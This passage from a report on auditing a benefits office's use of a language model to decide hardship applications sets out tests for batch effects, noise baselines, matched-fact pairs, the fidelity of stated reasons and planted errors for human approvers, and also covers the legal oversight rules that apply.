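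The hardship office would need records showing that officials use the time saved to spend longer on hard cases than before, and not just to clear more files per day. According to a former Cigna executive, the company used the cheaper process to deny claims it had previously paid.

Bulk approval would need evidence that the cases treated as clear really are clear. The approving official's agreement with the model can't establish this, because she has seen the model's answers. A second official should decide a random sample from the complete files without seeing any recommendation. Adding cases with known errors to the list would test whether the approving official is paying attention.

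However, a sample can easily miss rare exceptions. In the earlier example, the model recommended 273 refusals without flagging them, and three of those applicants had given good reasons for an exception. A random sample of 100 refusals would miss all three about a quarter of the time. At five minutes each, reading all 273 letters would take about 23 hours, or three working days. An office of this size might find it easier to read every refusal than to prove that reading them all is unnecessary.

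## How to test whether each case is considered

Reading every refusal would catch many of the hardship office's mistakes, but it wouldn't reveal what caused them. An auditor has to test separately for the influence of other cases, for a rule that leaves no room for exceptions, and for officials who sign decisions without reviewing them. Most of these tests need only the 1,000 applications and a copy of the live system, with the same model, prompt, batch size and settings. The copy must not be able to send letters or save anything to the office's records.

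### Measuring noise

If the auditor puts the applications into new batches and 9% of the decisions change, she can't attribute those changes to the new groupings until she knows how many decisions would have changed if she had rerun the original batches.

She therefore starts by running every application alone three times. The second run repeats the first exactly, so any flips in the decision come from rounding or from randomness in the model's choice of words. The third makes a trivial change, such as replacing "Case 412" with "File 412" or rewording an instruction without changing its meaning. She uses the flips between the first and third runs as the noise baseline.

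Without a baseline for how often decisions differ between identical runs, a harmless change can look alarming. Yao and colleagues had a model re-decide correctly recorded past cases before DeepSeek saw them. On borderline requests, 22–30% of DeepSeek's decisions differed from those it had made with the original records, but 14.7% differed when they simply repeated the original procedure. Only one of the four versions they tested changed clearly more decisions than this baseline.

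Rewording a case can change a fact by accident. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite US consumers' financial complaints in 36 writing styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. Three AI systems then chose a remedy for each version. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites for changes that could affect the remedy. One flagged 3.3% of them and the other 11.7%, but only 1.8% were flagged by both. Decisions varied almost as much among the rewrites that neither model flagged, so changed facts were probably not the main cause. Even so, a person should read any new wording before the auditor treats the change as trivial.

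### Changing the surroundings

The next runs put the applications back into batches and change one thing at a time, as far as possible.

| Run | What changes | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Live batch | 24 other applications join the prompt | The application alone |
| Relabelled batch | Only the case labels | Live batch, to measure noise |
| Reordered batch | The order of the same 25 applications | Live batch |
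| New neighbours | The other 24 applications, while the case keeps its position | Live batch |
| Strong neighbours | All 24 others plainly deserve a payment | Weak neighbours |
| Weak neighbours | None of the 24 others deserves a payment | Strong neighbours |

The batched runs need their own noise baseline, because a long prompt may be more or less sensitive to trivial changes than a short one. Replacing the neighbours also changes the order of the batch, so the auditor should check the reordered run before attributing a difference to the neighbours' finances. She should interleave the runs on the same day, so that a change in the provider's software isn't mistaken for an effect of the neighbours.

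Testing each application among strong neighbours and among weak ones is a stress test. Few real batches are so one-sided, so the result can show the direction of the neighbours' influence but not how often they matter in ordinary use. Suppose the auditor tests 100 applications this way and 14 get different verdicts, with 12 getting a payment only among weak neighbours and 2 only among strong ones. If the neighbours had no effect, each of the 14 would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least this uneven would then occur about 1.3% of the time, so contrast with the neighbours is a much better explanation than chance.

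All these runs, including the three runs of single applications, would cost about $75 at the prices used earlier for Claude Opus 5.5. If officials use one long conversation instead of batches, the auditor can compare the verdicts from that conversation with those from fresh conversations.

A system that retrieves past cases needs further tests on a copy of the office's records. The auditor first reverses the recorded decisions but not the facts. Then she removes the decisions and replaces cases whose facts support a payment with cases whose facts don't. Yao and colleagues found that decisions and facts pushed verdicts in opposite directions, so a test that replaced whole records could find little change even though both had a strong effect.

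They also included a run in which the search returned no past cases, because adding a search to the prompt might itself affect the model. Compared with that run, past cases whose facts supported approval lowered the approval rate by 22 points, while those whose facts supported refusal made no clear difference. The auditor can test an agent's memory the same way, by running each application with the memory empty.

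### How many cases are enough

Suppose relabelling the batches flips 3% of 1,000 decisions and new neighbours flip 9%. The excess is 6 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √((f₀ + f₁ − 2f₀₁ − (f₁ − f₀)²)/n),

where f₀ and f₁ are the two flip rates, f₀₁ is the share of cases that flip in both comparisons, and n is the number of cases. The margin is 2.1 points if no case flips in both and 1.5 if every noisy case also flips with new neighbours. The excess is therefore 6 points, give or take about 2, or roughly 40 to 80 people in every 1,000.

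This assumes that the cases are independent, but the 25 cases in a batch share a prompt. Xie and Alanwar allowed for this in their main comparison by resampling whole batches when they calculated the uncertainty. The auditor should do the same and expect the margin to change somewhat. With 250 cases, the margin would be about 4 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 4,000 cases.

Even if an auditor finds no flips in 300 cases, the true flip rate could still be near 1%, or about ten people in every 1,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the auditor would need about 3,000 cases without a flip.

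Running the model costs little, so an auditor can test every application and needs to sample mainly when people have to read the files. If she wants to know how often a careful official with the complete file disagrees with the system, it makes sense to sample more borderline cases, since most disagreements will probably concern those. She can find them as Yao and colleagues did, by running each case four times and picking the ones with mixed verdicts.

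If 200 of the 1,000 applications are borderline, she might give the official 100 of those and 100 of the 800 clear ones. Suppose the official disagrees with the system on 40 of the borderline cases and two of the clear ones. That is 42 out of 200, or 21%, but it exaggerates the problem because borderline cases make up half of the sample and only a fifth of the applications. Giving each group its proper weight produces

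0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2% = 9.6%,

with a margin of about 2.9 points. A simple random sample of 200 would have a margin of about 4.1 points, and she would need about 390 files to match the weighted result. At ten minutes a file, oversampling saves the official about 32 hours.

Weighting positions incorrectly can change whether a system passes a test. Xie and Alanwar kept some items in five fixed positions, including the first. Decisions in the first position were unusually stable, and it supplied a fifth of these observations even though it holds only one item in 25. Before running the experiment, they had set a test for whether the choice of neighbours mattered. The results passed with the original weights but were borderline once each position had its proper weight.

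Oversampling borderline cases also makes it less likely that anyone will check the woman's application in case 412. If the model misses her last paragraph all four times, her case counts as clear, and only one in eight clear cases is sampled. Even if the official finds no mistakes in the 100 clear cases sampled, the error rate among all clear cases could still be about 3%, or 24 people. The auditor should therefore treat clear refusals as a separate group and take a large sample of them.

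### Pairs that differ in one fact

A system that refuses everyone passes every test of separability, because its verdicts never change with the neighbouring cases, their order or the wording. The auditor therefore also has to check that the system's verdicts change when they should.

To test whether the system considers each case, a tester needs matched pairs of applications. In one application, the applicant has £1,400 in savings and gives no reason for an exception. The other is identical except for a paragraph explaining that the money will pay for a funeral next week. The system should refuse the first and either grant the second or refer it to an official. If it does, the test shows that this decisive fact can change the outcome.

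The auditor also tests pairs of applications that differ only in one irrelevant fact, because a system that granted every application with an extra paragraph would pass a test that used only decisive facts. For example, one application might have an added paragraph about the applicant's football team, as long as the paragraph used to add a decisive fact. The verdict should be the same for both applications in the pair.

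In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of pair to test models on hiring decisions. In some pairs, one CV had one to three more relevant qualifications, and the model should have chosen it. In others, the CVs were equally good but gave different signals of race or gender, and the model should have declined to choose. For software engineering jobs, Gemma 3 12B picked the better CV in 96% of unequal pairs but declined to choose in only 37% of equal ones. Llama 3.3 70B picked the better CV in only 72% of unequal pairs but declined to choose in 96% of equal ones. An employer who tested these two models with only one kind of pair would have preferred the one that did worse on the other kind. Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both, with 97% and 95%. All three models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may perform differently.

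Models may be particularly weak at exceptions. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people and 13 models six scenarios with a stated policy and a reason to depart from it. In one, a family's income was one dollar above the limit for a welfare benefit, and 79.1% of the people approved the payment. In nearly all the comparisons, the models refused exceptions far more often than people did, and they often gave little weight to how small the breach was. People's willingness to bend a rule doesn't prove that bending it is right, and some limits are absolute. The models tested are also well behind the best available now. But an office can't assume that a newer model will make exceptions just because it can understand the letter.

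*SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models apply written policies, found that models often made the opposite mistake, applying an exception because one phrase resembled it even though the rest of the text showed that it didn't fit. The auditor should therefore include decoys, such as an applicant whose insurance has already paid for the funeral. She should also put the decisive paragraph in different parts of the letter and repeat the pairs inside live batches, since a model might account for the funeral in a short prompt but miss it among 24 other applications.

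People who know the scheme should write or check the pairs, and agree on the right answers before they see any verdicts. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), an AI-built answer key differed from human readers on the outcome of 18 of 60 cases. In the disagreements the researchers inspected, the readers had often relied on a second clause that the key left out. Real letters are also harder than invented ones. When Castleman and colleagues switched to real CVs, the share of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points on average. The office's own successful appeals are probably the best source of decisive facts.

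If the system responds correctly to 90 of 100 decisive facts, its true rate is probably between 83% and 94%. To show that the system misses fewer than one in 100, an office would need about 300 pairs without a failure. If the system fails and the office retrains the model on examples of good exceptions, the auditor needs pairs that the model hasn't seen.

### Do the reasons belong to the case?

An easy first test of the system's reasons is to ask readers to match them to cases. The auditor takes 25 refused applications from people with similar savings, removes names and case numbers from the reasons, and shuffles them. Guessing gives one correct match on average, regardless of the number of cases. If readers do no better than that, the reasons contain nothing specific to the applicants. A reason like "Savings above limit" would fail because it could fit any of the 25 applications. The auditor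 should also test officials' own reasons, because they may not do much better.

Good matching shows that a reason describes the case, but the model may still have decided on other grounds. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points out that a system that knows only the outcome could write an equally plausible explanation. One check is to give the model the opposite verdict and ask for an explanation. If it defends both verdicts equally well, its explanations are poor evidence of how it decided.

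The auditor can also test a stated reason by supplying what it says is missing. If the model's reason for refusing an application was "there is no evidence of funeral costs", she adds the undertaker's bill and runs the case again. Rastogi (2026) tried this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using small open-weight models that chose between short profiles of films and people. When a model's stated reason for rejecting an option was that its profile lacked a fact, Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact. In one of three experiments, this changed the choice clearly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same profile. The other two found no clear difference. An irrelevant sentence could also change the choice, so the auditor needs to run the case with one added as a control.

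Rastogi also found that in about 32% of specific complaints about a missing fact, the fact was in the profile. An auditor can catch these errors without a second run by checking whether each reason is true of the file. In case 412, for example, "The applicant gives no reason for holding the savings" would be false, and the auditor would see what the model had missed.

A true reason can still fail the test if there are several grounds for refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) warns that correcting one reason achieves nothing when another is enough for refusal on its own. For example, if an applicant has too much in savings and also lives outside the district, explaining the savings won't change the verdict. The auditor should test applications that have only one ground for refusal, or correct all the grounds together.

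### Planting errors for the approver

The auditor tests the official who approves the list by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to it. These cases should use invented applicants, and someone has to remove them before any letters go out. Officials should know that such tests take place, but not which cases are tests.

Airports already do this with "threat image projection", in which equipment adds a virtual image of a threat to the X-ray picture of a bag. EU aviation security rules provide for the technique. One regulation, reproduced by Lexploria, gives its purpose as improving screeners' performance. A later regulation, in the Government of Gibraltar's online collection, has a section on it.

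Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system found 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. People may do better, but they also have trouble noticing what is missing. In the hardship office, the obvious test is a one-line summary that leaves out the funeral.

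If the official catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be from about 39% to 78%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to 50–69%. Too many planted errors at once would make her more alert than usual, so the office may need to spread the test over several months. It also has to count the correct recommendations she overturns, because an official who rejects every recommendation will catch every error.

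A second round of testing can help explain a poor result. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes testing reviewers both under ordinary conditions and with an explicit request to look for errors, and recording the time and access each reviewer had. If the official catches half of the errors normally and nearly all when asked to look, she probably needs more time or a better reason to disagree. If she catches half under both conditions, the screen may not show her the facts.

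The office can also require the official to decide some cases before she sees the recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known remedies for rubber-stamping, along with checking a sample of the cases where officials agreed with the recommendation and requiring officials to give a reason whether they agree or disagree. Comparing the decisions she makes before seeing the recommendation with those she makes after shows how far it changes her decisions, though she may take more care when she has to decide first.

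### What result is good enough?

The office should aim for no flips caused by other cases beyond those expected from noise. Putting each application in its own prompt removes the influence of other cases for less than a dollar per 1,000 applications, so the office has little reason to accept any of it. No test can prove that an effect is exactly zero, so the office has to choose a limit, such as one extra flip per 100 cases, and require the upper end of the margin of error to fall below it.

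Requiring the whole range of plausible effects to fall below the limit is stricter than asking whether the test found a significant effect. Suppose noise flips 3% of 1,000 decisions and new neighbours flip 3.5%. The excess is half a percentage point, with a range from about −1 to +2. The difference isn't significant, but it could still affect 20 people in every 1,000, so a system with a limit of one percentage point has not passed.

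Researchers often set their limits for the opposite purpose. Before their main experiment, Xie and Alanwar decided to claim a general effect on a task only if the lower end of the range was at least 2 points for most models. Star ratings didn't meet that standard, but an office couldn't use this as proof that batching them is safe, because the upper ends of the ranges were 2.3–2.9 points. Priest, by contrast, chose some limits after seeing the results, so he treats them only as descriptions of size.

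Limits on differences between groups can't replace tests of individual cases. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The systems that Priest tested were well inside that limit. The rates at which complaints won money differed by less than half a percentage point between styles associated with different ages, levels of education and social status. But individual complaints received different decisions when only the style changed.

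Setting a limit for missed exceptions is harder, because no method will catch them all. The office could give the same pairs to its officials and require the system to do at least as well. The office should count a referral to an official as much less serious than a wrong refusal, since the applicant still has a chance. The results should also show which reasons the system misses, because a system that handles 95% of decisive facts correctly may still fail nearly every applicant who is saving for a funeral.

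The supplier shouldn't set these limits, because it benefits if they are lenient. The auditor can measure how much luck the system adds, but has no authority to decide how much of it applicants should bear. That decision belongs to those who answer for the scheme, such as a council's elected members. They should consult officials, advice charities and people who have applied, then publish the limits before the test. A court could find the process unlawful even if the system passed.

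A passing result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays and compared five pairs of versions. All five changes made the grading stricter or more lenient, in one case by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. The office could keep a similar set of applications and rerun it whenever the supplier updates the model. Sunkavalli also found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate, so steady results on that set wouldn't show that the verdicts were right.

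### What existing rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a test of approvers. For high-risk systems, Article 14 provides for human overseers who can interpret the output, override it, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these duties into audit questions, such as whether overseers can change results outside a few predefined situations. An office could answer many of these from its manuals and training records.

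*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes tests ranging from a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training and has a stop button, to an experiment that measures whether overseers detect and correct wrong outputs. Cigna's doctors would presumably have satisfied much of the checklist, since they were qualified and could refuse to sign. Planting errors is an experimental test, which takes more expertise and money than a checklist.

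Other rules require decision-makers to give reasons, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026) discusses two EU examples. The Digital Services Act obliges online platforms that remove content or restrict accounts to give "a clear and specific statement of reasons", including the facts they relied on and whether they used automated means. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither rule requires an experiment to check that the stated reason affected the decision.

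New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits compare groups, so a tool could pass even if individual results depended on the order of cases in the file. None of these rules specifically requires an office to swap the cases next to a given case or to test pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact. In England, the duty to make reasonable inquiries might lead a court to expect something similar, but this is not yet an established standard.

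### What the tests cannot show

The pairs can show that a funeral changes the decision, but not whether the office met its duty to hear the woman, because that duty may require a person to consider what she wrote. They also can't show that the £1,000 limit is lawful or sensible.

The tests begin with an application already submitted, so they also can't detect a form that leaves no space to explain savings. The auditor should fill in the public form herself, as an applicant with an unusual problem, and check whether the details of that problem reach the prompt.

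The pairs test only the decisive facts that somebody thought of, so the system may still fail on others. Castleman and colleagues describe good results on their test as necessary but not sufficient. The auditor is more likely to catch these failures if people outside the office write some of the pairs, but the pairs will never cover every decisive fact.

Finally, a flip rate for 1,000 applications doesn't show what happened in any one of them. To challenge her refusal, the woman in case 412 would still need reruns of her own application. If the model granted it in ten reruns alone and refused it in ten reruns with its original batch, that would be strong evidence that the batch changed the outcome. Such reruns are possible only if the office has kept the full prompt, with all 25 applications in their original order, and can still use the same version of the model.
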